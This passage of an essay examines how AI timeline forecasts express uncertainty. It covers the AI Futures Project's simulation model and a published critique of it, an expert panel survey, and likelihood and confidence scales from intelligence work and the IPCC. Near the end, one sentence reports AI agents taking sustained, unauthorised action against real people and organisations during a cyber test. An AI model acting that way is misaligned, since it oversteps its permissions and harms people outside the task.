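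Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 30% but says 50% to look balanced worsens their expected score from 0.21 to 0.25. A forecast that only calls an outcome "plausible" cannot be scored this way because it gives no probability.

Almost no long-range AI forecasts have been scored yet, but a person who gives percentiles for the 2030s can also give them for the end of next year. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets on the questions that divide them, and keep scorecards to encourage the losers to honour the result. For AI, people who expect progress to plateau and people who expect it to accelerate would have to find a near-term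 question on which their probabilities clearly differ.

Numbers can also be used in calculations. If an official trusts two advisers equally, and one gives a probability of 10% and the other 40%, the official can average them to 25% and multiply that by the damage that being unprepared would cause. If the advisers say only "plausible" and "hard to rule out", the official has to make up the probabilities. Two researchers who both expect powerful AI "fairly soon" may not discover that their forecasts are twenty years apart until they write down the years.

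Percentiles can look more exact than the judgement behind them. This worry is fair for a single number such as 62%, but less so for a range, because a forecaster who knows little can give a very wide one. A person with almost no evidence may not have a definite probability to report at all. This is a harder problem, and it belongs to the case for measuring ignorance separately.

### How the AI Futures Project builds its percentiles

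In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that drew wide attention. In it, AI systems almost fully automate coding at a leading AI company in early 2027, and within about a year AI is far better than people at every cognitive task. Unlike the two government reports, the scenario came with numerical forecasts of when these events might happen.

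Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in an August 2026 podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that 2027 was roughly lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for broadly superhuman AI when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, although the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. The year was not the team's median, though some press coverage treated it as a firm prediction.

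In December 2025 the group published a replacement for its earlier models. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates progress towards several milestones, of which the first is the Automated Coder, an AI system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The group says openly that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". To forecast the Automated Coder, a forecaster goes through these steps:

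1. Estimate how quickly the 80% time horizon is doubling at present. METR's measurements constrain this input fairly well. Lifland and Kokotajlo initially used a median of 5.5 months.
2. Guess how long the horizon must be for an AI system to count as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median was three years of human work. METR has no tasks of anything like that length, so this is almost pure judgement.
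3. Guess whether each doubling will be easier than the last, and by how much.
4. Project the inputs to AI progress, mainly computing power and researchers, and estimate how much AI systems will speed up the research themselves.
5. Replace each uncertain number with a probability distribution. A computer draws one value from every distribution, runs the model, records the date on which the Automated Coder arrives, and repeats this many times. This is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. The date by which 10% of the runs have reached the milestone is the model's 10th percentile.
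6. Adjust the result for whatever the model leaves out. The outcome is an *all-things-considered forecast*.

The third step has the least evidence behind it. Lifland gives about a 90% probability that successive doublings get easier, with a wide spread for how much easier. He told AXRP that he compared pairs of jumps, such as from one-minute to five-minute tasks and from 100-year to 500-year tasks, and asked himself which was harder. His intuition is that an AI system able to do 100-year tasks already has nearly all the skills it needs for 500-year tasks. He recorded these judgements before seeing what they implied for the model, then chose the setting that matched them best. He also gave a little weight to how well the curve fitted past data.

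This guess has a large effect on the forecast date. When Kokotajlo kept his other inputs and made the growth purely exponential, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Shortening the doubling time to about four months, the recent pace, then moved it earlier, to 2030.

### Lifland's and Kokotajlo's adjustments

With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030. His all-things-considered forecast had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085.

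Lifland gave two main reasons for moving the median later. First, the new model probably contained mistakes nobody had found. The earlier *AI 2027* model's median for a similar milestone had been December 2028, and Lifland had moved his own forecast to 2030 out of general caution. He now thought the 2030 forecast looked more accurate. He made a smaller allowance this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Second, the new model assumes that training data improve in proportion to algorithms, but Lifland suspected that data could hold progress back, especially if companies cannot rely fully on AI-generated data.

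The final range is lopsided, with five years between the 10th percentile and the median and more than fifty between the median and the 90th. The simulation had put the 90th percentile at 2062, so judgement added 23 years to the upper end. The median of 2032 alone leaves out most of the forecast, including a one-in-ten chance that full coding automation takes at least another six decades.

Not all of Lifland's adjustments were cautious. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years, and he raised it to 60% because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

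Kokotajlo handled the gap between model and intuition differently. He felt that the Automated Coder was less than five years away but suspected that this instinct was wrong, so he kept the model's median and widened the range at both ends. He put 9% on dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and 6% on artificial general intelligence still not existing in 2050. Readers cannot examine the private information that he said pointed towards earlier dates, but they can examine the rest. Someone who thinks Lifland worries too much about data can undo that adjustment, or enter different inputs on the group's website.

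### What changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, Lifland to 4.5 months and Kokotajlo to 4 months, because of METR's enlarged task suite and its results for newer AI systems. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is a much looser inference than the one from METR's data.

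By the middle of the year, the AI Futures Project had added two more methods for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the other extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster weights the three methods, putting most of the weight on uplift, and the model combines the results. The forecasts moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier because events had been running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. A third forecaster thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%.

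Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the three methods gave similar dates. That seems justified only to a small degree, because the same few people guessed the inputs to all three and already had a rough idea of the date they expected. The group acknowledges that unconscious bias is possible and says its members tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before choosing his.

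The same update showed that the forecasters had not agreed on whether they were predicting when milestones would actually occur, including any delay from government intervention, or when they would occur if AI developers went as fast as technically possible. Some had been assuming the second without saying so, and no interval could have fixed that. From mid-2026, all of the group's forecasts use the second meaning. A slowdown imposed by law would therefore not count against them, and anyone who wants a forecast of actual events has to account for the chance of such a slowdown.

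### A simulation with two guesses

The group's simplified uplift model is small enough to show where the width of a simulated range comes from. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no speed-up, so the model assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is u today and must reach U for an Automated Coder, and each doubling takes D months, the waiting time is

T = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

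Kokotajlo's medians were a starting uplift (u) of 2, a target uplift (U) of 20 and a doubling time (D) of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

Now treat the number of doublings and the length of each doubling as two separate guesses. Keep their medians at 4.25 and 5 months, and give each a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the 80% interval for each guess runs from half its median to twice its median. A Monte Carlo simulation would draw pairs of values, multiply them and sort the products. For lognormal distributions there is also an exact formula. If the intervals extend by factors of a and b on either side of the medians, the interval for the product extends by a factor k, where

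(ln k)² = (ln a)² + (ln b)²

With a and b both equal to 2, k is 2.67, and the 80% interval for the arrival of the Automated Coder runs from 8 to 57 months. The table shows the results when only the guessed widths change.

| 80% interval guessed for each input | 80% interval for the waiting time |
|---|---|
| Within a factor of 1.2 of the median | 16 to 27 months |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 12 to 38 months |
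| Within a factor of 2 | 8 to 57 months |
| Within a factor of 3 | 4 to 100 months |

Every row has a median of 21 months and uses exactly the same data. The forecaster supplies the width, and the computer calculates what follows from it, so ten million runs would give the same interval as ten thousand, only with less numerical noise. The width of METR's confidence interval, by contrast, comes from the variation among tasks and attempts.

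The forecaster must also decide whether the errors in the two guesses are related. With factors of 2, errors that always go in the same direction would widen the interval to 5 to 85 months, while errors that always cancel would leave exactly 21 months. The AI Futures Project includes some correlations of this kind in its full model, and they are also based on judgement.

The arithmetic is still worth doing. Few people would guess that two uncertainties of a factor of 2 combine into a factor of 2.67, and the calculation shows which uncertainties matter. If one input is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the other by a factor of 1.5, the interval is 7 to 69 months. Knowing the second input exactly would narrow the interval only to 7 to 64 months, so research should go into the first.

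Evidence can also show that a guessed range is too narrow. For present-day uplift, Kokotajlo had a METR study, which found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and a survey of Anthropic's employees, whose answers averaged 4. METR thought its figure was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The survey's average may well be too high, since employees of an AI company may overestimate the benefit. With the other two medians unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of 44 months and an uplift of 4 gives 13 months. A forecaster who gave a much narrower range than that would need to explain why.

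### titotal's critique of the 2027 models

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published a long critique of the models behind *AI 2027*. Those models forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The main complaint was that *AI 2027* presented guesses as though they were rigorous modelling.

titotal's most damaging point concerned the choice of curve. The forecasters put 45% on exponential growth in the time horizon, 45% on faster growth and 10% on slower growth. For the faster case they made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and infinitely many doublings then fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years wherever it starts. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds.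 The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most common simulated date was still mid-2026.

titotal thought that the group's arguments for this curve were weak and that several of them would have supported any accelerating curve equally well. Even the nominally exponential case accelerated, because the model added a speed-up from AI-assisted research to every curve. When titotal ran that speed-up backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated elsewhere that AI tools had made progress on algorithms only 3% to 30% faster.

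According to the critique, the forecasters also allowed for too little uncertainty in sensitive inputs. They used the same starting horizon of 15 minutes in every run, although METR had published error bars for it. They also used the same 10% reduction in every run, although it was one of their most influential guesses. A reduction of 5% would have put the infinite horizon 90 months away, and one of 15% would have put it 30 months away.

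To show how little METR's results settled, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them. Two forecasters on the project disagreed about the 80% horizon a superhuman coder would need. Their central guesses were 1.5 months and ten years, so each curve gives two dates for the coder's arrival.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
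| *AI 2027* accelerating curve, with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-shaped growth with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them and did not consider them equally likely. The first two have since failed at the lower threshold, as METR's estimate for Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 was an 80% horizon of about three hours. In mid-2025, though, the choice among the six rested mostly on which data points and arguments a forecaster trusted.

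### The reply, and what each side conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that nobody could validate every part of such a model against data without leaving out factors that obviously matter. They considered their model the least bad one available, and thought publishing it made their reasoning more transparent and gave others something to improve. They defended adjusting inputs by judgement and found titotal's gentler curve less plausible than their own if growth was to accelerate at all. Lifland said that someone who accepted the rest of the model but ruled out any built-in acceleration would still get a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

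They also dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, agreed that the "exponential" label needed explaining, and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. Lifland apologised for a widely shared graph of the forecast that did not represent typical runs of the model. He had already added uncertainty about the 10% figure in an updated model. In the discussion, he admitted that he had probably tuned some inputs towards his existing beliefs unintentionally, and that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

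titotal gave ground too. The critique had accused the authors of hiding the fact that they set one input by hand instead of taking it from a fitted curve. titotal withdrew the charge of falsehood after finding the input in a table, while maintaining that the text was misleading. titotal also said that rough models can be useful exercises and objected mainly to people treating them as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them.

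They still disagree about whether a poorly supported number is better than none. titotal declined to offer a rival model and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, which is close to the argument for unweighted scenarios. Lifland answered that timelines matter and that any forecast of them needs some intuitive inputs, so forecasters should make those inputs public. He seems right about this, since even extending METR's exponential to 2031 requires a judgement that the trend will continue. But titotal was right that a long technical appendix can make readers overestimate how much of a forecast comes from evidence.

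The later history supports both of them. With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 model's median for a superhuman coder was five years later than that of one of the *AI 2027* models. Using median inputs for both, the group attributed about two years of the difference to a smaller estimated speedup from AI-assisted research. The old model had ignored that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and it contained a bug. The group attributed about one year each to revised inputs, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need. Corrections to the model had changed the group's views more than new evidence about AI had. The new model gave a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date.

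So the original range left out much of the important uncertainty about the model's form. But critics could find the faults because the group had published its code and inputs, and the group could then say how many years each correction moved the forecast. A verbal forecast that AI would automate coding "quite soon" might have contained the same errors without anyone noticing.

### Asking a panel of experts for probabilities

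A survey can collect numerical judgements from hundreds of people who have not built a model. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts questions every month to AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier questions. Participants explain their answers in writing, and the institute repeats some questions to see how views change.

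When forecasters attach probabilities to scenarios, readers can measure small shifts in judgement that could not be measured from unweighted scenarios. In one repeated survey question, participants divide 100% among levels of impact that AI might have on society by 2040. Level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Among the experts who had also answered in 2025, the average expected level had risen from 7.86 to 8.06.

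Other questions allow a direct comparison between groups. The median expert thought there was an even chance that by 2030 an AI system would have an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on METR's software tasks. The superforecasters' median year was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

A percentile is useful only together with its condition, as the panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence shows. The survey defined this as a commercially available system that can outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall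 chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. These overall figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers.

A panel also makes it possible to separate two reasons why a combined forecast is wide. Each expert may be unsure, and the experts may disagree with one another. Statisticians can split the variance, a measure of spread, as follows:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

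Suppose one expert expects a milestone in 2035 and another expects it in 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The average variance within the forecasts is 100. The two means lie 10 years either side of 2045, so their variance is also 100. The combined forecast has a variance of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14 years. Half of the variance comes from the uncertainty within each forecast and half from the disagreement between the experts.

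*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' individual uncertainty and the disagreement between them each accounted for roughly half of the total variation across its questions. A chart of the experts' best guesses therefore leaves out about half of the variation because it omits their individual uncertainty, and an interview with a single expert leaves out the half that comes from disagreement. Recruiting more experts would improve the estimates of both but would not eliminate either.

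### The three-way question

A question in the panel's first wave shows how unclear wording can make a number badly misleading. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and forecast which would best match reality, without the option of "none of these". Critics objected that even the slow description included a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.

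One of the survey's authors replied that "best matching" covers every outcome, because a future with less progress than the slow scenario still matches that scenario best. The answers can therefore add up to 100%, which was not possible with the unweighted government scenarios. But an expert who expects a complete plateau gives the same answer as one who expects exactly the slow scenario. The author agreed that the report should have included the "best matching" qualification, and said that other questions on the panel covered the extremes better. The slow scenario's description may also have anchored participants, leading them to treat a great deal of progress as the minimum.

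The survey also had a less visible problem, which titotal described in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The report originally presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the experts' probability that it would happen.

An expert's own probability of rapid progress can be far from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 20% will choose it otherwise. If this expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected share of the panel is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The institute scored forecasts by squared error, so 36% would also be the expert's best answer. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered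 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. But some participants probably ignored the wording and gave their own probability, and one superforecaster admitted having done so. The published 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

The institute corrected the text of its report and defended the design. It argued that panellists in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so asking about their votes gives the question an answer the institute can score. It also argued that the panel's verdict is more trustworthy than any one member's, and that the report's main findings did not depend on this question. titotal accepted the last point and suggested asking each expert first for their own probability and then, separately, how the panel would vote.

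The 2026 question on artificial general intelligence is better because it asks for an actual probability, but the event in question is still that a majority of the panel agrees such AI exists. An expert who expects the technology in 2040, and expects colleagues to take another five years to accept that it exists, should answer 2045.

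## The case for defined words and separate confidence ratings

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have long used a compromise between bare percentages and scenarios without probabilities. They choose from a short list of likelihood words, such as "unlikely" or "very likely", each defined as a fixed range of percentages, and they rate the quality of the evidence separately. One British forecast about AI uses only one of these two practices, while two of the best-known official reports on AI describe the future in words with no defined range.

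### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies judged it "a serious possibility" that the Soviet Union's satellite states would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him how likely an attack was meant to be. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant by the phrase. They had agreed on the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

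Kent and a colleague tried to prevent this by tying words to numbers. They first listed eleven expressions, but the distinctions between them were finer than the evidence could support. Their second list had five:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

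Kent reserved the word "possible", without any adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. The word would prompt readers to make contingency plans, much as an unweighted scenario does. He warned that it would lose this effect if analysts used it too often.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds. They argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word, and Kent admitted there was truth in this. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that analysts broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed about many other terms. A later section covers experiments on whether a published definition solves the problem for readers.

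### How the climate panel separates likelihood from confidence

Kent's list leaves out the quality of the evidence. Two analysts can both say "probably not" even if one has studied the question for years and the other has made a quick guess. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) addresses this by using two scales.

*Likelihood* is the probability of an outcome. The IPCC's likelihood terms overlap. "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 100% and "very likely" means 90% to 100%, so a "very likely" outcome is also "likely".

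*Confidence* is a judgement about how well founded a finding is. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with both ratings, but there is no formula, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same combination. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat confidence as a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean 50%.

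Which scale authors may use depends on what they know:

| What the authors know about a quantity | What they report |
|---|---|
| The processes behind it are poorly understood | Only the ratings for evidence and agreement |
| Its direction, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
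| A probability | A likelihood, if confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | Percentiles or a chart, if confidence is high or very high |

An IPCC likelihood given without a confidence level implies that confidence is at least high. The IPCC's rules also forbid authors to write "about as likely as not" when they do not know how likely something is. They must instead show their lack of knowledge through the ratings for evidence and agreement.

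Under these rules, authors could say very little about the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Experts disagree about the mechanisms as well as the date, so the entry would probably read "limited evidence, low agreement", with no likelihood. The rules accept a formal expert survey as the basis for a distribution, but only if the authors have high confidence in the result. High confidence would be hard to justify for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation. AI forecasters using the IPCC's method would thus produce something close to the OECD's unweighted scenarios, although readers would at least learn why there was no number.

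IPCC authors have widely adopted the confidence scale, according to a 2020 analysis by Janzwood summarised in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), but they mostly left "very low confidence" statements out of their final reports. Mastrandrea and colleagues had asked authors to present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern. AI reports would need to use that exception often, because some of the outcomes that worry governments most have the least evidence.

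### The American and British scales

Intelligence analysts cannot wait for high confidence before they give a likelihood, so their rules let them pair any likelihood with any level of confidence. The American rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The British rules are in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), which calls its likelihood scale the probability yardstick.

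| Term | Kent | IPCC | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 99–100% | 95–99% | 95% to under 100% |
| Very or highly likely | – | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| About even | 40–60% | 33–66% | 45–55% | – |
| Realistic possibility | – | – | – | 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely or probably not | 20–40% | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
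| Very or highly unlikely | – | 0–10% | 5–20% | 10–20% |
| Remote, exceptionally unlikely or almost certainly not | 2–12% | 0–1% | 1–5% | above 0% to 5% |

An event with an 85% chance is "likely" in an IPCC report but "very likely" or "highly likely" in an intelligence assessment, so a defined word is only useful with its own table. The British scale has no term for some values, such as 22% or exactly 50%, so analysts have to round. Its term "realistic possibility" also puts an adjective in front of "possibility", which Kent's first rule forbade. The scale defines the phrase clearly, but a reader who has not seen the definition could misread it as easily as "serious possibility".

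The UK government uses words that each stand for a range of probabilities. It argues that a figure such as 55% would look too precise, since most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data. Forecasts expressed this way usually lose little accuracy. If a British "likely" is scored as 65%, the middle of its range, the analyst's real probability can differ by at most 10 percentage points, which worsens the expected Brier score by no more than 0.1², or 0.01. The IPCC's "likely" covers a wider range and could worsen it by almost 0.03.

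The loss is much more serious for rare disasters. In Britain, a "remote chance" could mean 5% or 0.05%, and the expected damage would differ by a factor of 100. Forecasters should give numbers for such risks if they can. Words are not essential to the system. According to a later CIA article, America's Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, with letters to show confidence in the sources. The agency dropped the experiment, although some of its later reports still gave numerical odds.

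American and British analysts rate confidence in similar ways. The Americans consider the logic and evidence behind a judgement and how well they understand the topic. The British choose High, Moderate or Low after assessing the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where possible, how to reduce that uncertainty. A forecast based on METR's time horizons might do fairly well on information and rigour but badly on the complexity and changeability of the subject.

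### What AI reports do

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most prominent official assessment of AI, does not tie its likelihood words to percentages in its summary or its outlook to 2030. It uses "likely" both for a forecast, that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", and for a claim about the present, that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Readers cannot tell whether the two claims are meant to be equally probable. The outlook to 2030, which presents the four OECD scenarios, uses "plausible" for everything from a stall to a dramatic acceleration.

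The same outlook contains some probabilities, but they come from outside forecasters. In one pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, while superforecasters gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues report both figures without adding their own.

They handle the quality of evidence by listing "evidence gaps", which they say should guide future research. One gap is how far AI can automate its own development. The list is more useful to a researcher than the words "low confidence", but an official can't use it to compare two findings quickly. They could easily have added ratings, since their introduction already separates risks with robust evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from risks whose evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

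The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI systems, gave standard errors for many test results. It also reported that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus if they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. But AISI expressed its view of the future in words, writing that it is "plausible" that current trends "may lead" to artificial general intelligence in the coming years. Kent advised against combining two hedges like this, because "it may be possible" is even vaguer than "it is possible".

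AISI reasonably warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast, since its tests do not capture everything that will determine AI's effects in the real world. But the report's sentence about artificial general intelligence is a forecast, and many readers will remember it as one.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) comes closer to the full system. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, applied the probability yardstick to its judgements and printed the scale near the beginning. But it gave no confidence ratings, so readers could not tell which judgements had strong evidence.

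Safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to deploy, also often leave readers unsure how confident to be in their claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the claim that a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Developers can rarely make such a claim with certainty.

### Rewriting one claim

The NCSC judged in 2025 that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was "unlikely to 2027". On the yardstick that means a 25% to 35% chance, which is high for something so serious. Yet in the next sentence the NCSC wrote, without qualification, that skilled attackers would need to stay involved. Kent had worried about this problem, because calling an event with a 30% chance "improbable" makes it sound negligible even though it may deserve a lot of attention.

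A fuller version might have read as follows. The definition of the attack and the confidence rating are illustrative, not the NCSC's.

> It is unlikely (25–35%) that, by the end of 2027, an AI system will break into a well-defended company network and steal data from it without human help once the attack has started. We have low confidence in this judgement. AI systems are improving quickly at individual steps of an attack, but few tests have covered whole attacks. We would raise the estimate considerably if a system completed a realistic simulated attack on its own.

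The first sentence replaces "advanced" with an event that someone could check, and gives a deadline. A bank could use the 25% to 35% range to compare this threat with others. Because the confidence rating is low, the bank should not commit to a five-year security plan based on that range, and should watch for the news described in the last sentence. If the rating were high, the bank could budget for roughly a 30% risk and review the decision much less often.

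The evidence did change quickly. In spring 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second AI system to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. In May it found that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete was doubling faster than before. Later that year it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. An analyst revising the judgement today would have to raise it well above "unlikely", and might decide that the event, as the NCSC originally worded it, had already happened. The 2025 estimate of 25% to 35% may still have been reasonable, because events with that probability happen fairly often, but a low confidence rating would have prepared readers for a large revision.

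### Whether low confidence in a likelihood means anything

Critics object that a probability should already reflect how good the evidence is. An analyst who distrusts the signs of an invasion should lower the probability of an invasion, so it is unclear what a second rating would add.

The National Intelligence University, part of the American intelligence community, also made this criticism in a 2019 paper, released in 2024, arguing that the same factors determine both the likelihood and confidence ratings. In an invented example, it found it plausible for analysts to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, but nonsensical to say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade.

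It also found that agencies used different criteria for confidence and seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes had included confidence levels without explaining them, and later guidance had not cleared up the confusion. Senior officials had trouble with sentences that gave both a likelihood and a confidence level, and ODNI now forbids analysts to put both in one sentence. The university considered clarifying the guidance, redesigning the ratings, replacing them, and leaving them alone.

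The best argument for a separate confidence rating is that it shows how far new evidence could move the estimate. The UK government explicitly includes this in its definition of confidence. *Strength of knowledge*, a similar rating in risk analysis, serves the same purpose. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes it mainly as a tool for people making decisions such as whether to collect more data. A low rating does not mean the analysts did poor work.

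Suppose two analysts both put the chance of an automated attack at 30%. A major test is due in six months, and both think there is a 25% chance that an AI system will pass it.

| Analyst | Estimate now | If a system passes | If none passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 30% | 75% | 15% |
| High confidence | 30% | 36% | 28% |

Each analyst's possible future estimates average 30%: 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 15% for the first, and 0.25 × 36% + 0.75 × 28% for the second. They must average to the current estimate, because an analyst who expected the evidence to push the estimate upwards should raise it now. So low confidence is no reason to adjust the 30% up or down, but it makes waiting for the test much more useful to someone relying on the first analyst, if the delay does little harm.

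The same rule explains the Sylvania examples. If an analyst's probability today is p, the chance that evidence will ever bring it down to r or lower is at most

(1 − p)/(1 − r)

An analyst who gives a 65% chance of invasion can, without contradiction, also give up to a 70% chance that the estimate will at some point fall to 50% or lower. At 97%, the limit is 6%, so an analyst who is almost certain cannot also expect a large revision. The university was right about its second example, but that example does not show that confidence ratings are meaningless nearer the middle of the scale, where many judgements about AI in 2030 fall.

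The reply works less well for the ratings that agencies use, because weak evidence does not always make an estimate likely to change. Outsiders may have poor evidence about an AI company's secret research and no prospect of better evidence before they must decide. Their estimate would hardly move, yet most analysts would still report low confidence. Forecasters could avoid the ambiguity by stating how much they expect the estimate to move, as in "We put this at 30% now and expect to put it between 15% and 75% after next year's tests." Readers could later check that statement against the revised estimate, which they cannot do with the word "low".

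## The case for measuring ignorance separately from probability

Readers can see from a "low confidence" rating that the evidence behind a probability is weak, but not how much of it supports the claim and how much counts against it. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants forecasters to give these amounts as numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, May 2026), he argues that a single probability mixes three questions: how likely an event is, how well the evidence supports it, and how far the evidence is from ruling it out. The three answers differ most when ignorance outweighs randomness. Lohn writes about catastrophes caused by AI, which have no record of past cases, but his method works for any claim that will turn out true or false.

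### Three answers about one die

Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star on it and two are blank. You know nothing about the other three. If someone asks about the chance of rolling a star, you could reasonably give any of these answers:

- **1/3**, if the question is how likely a star is. One of the three sides you have seen has a star, and you assume that the hidden sides are similar.
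- **1/6**, if the question is how strongly the evidence supports a star. You know of only one side out of six that has one.
- **4/6**, if the question is whether a star could come up. Two sides certainly have no star, and the other four might.

Lohn calls the second answer *Belief*, meaning the strength of the evidence for a claim. The third is *Plausibility*, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim:

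Plausibility of a claim = 1 − Belief in its opposite
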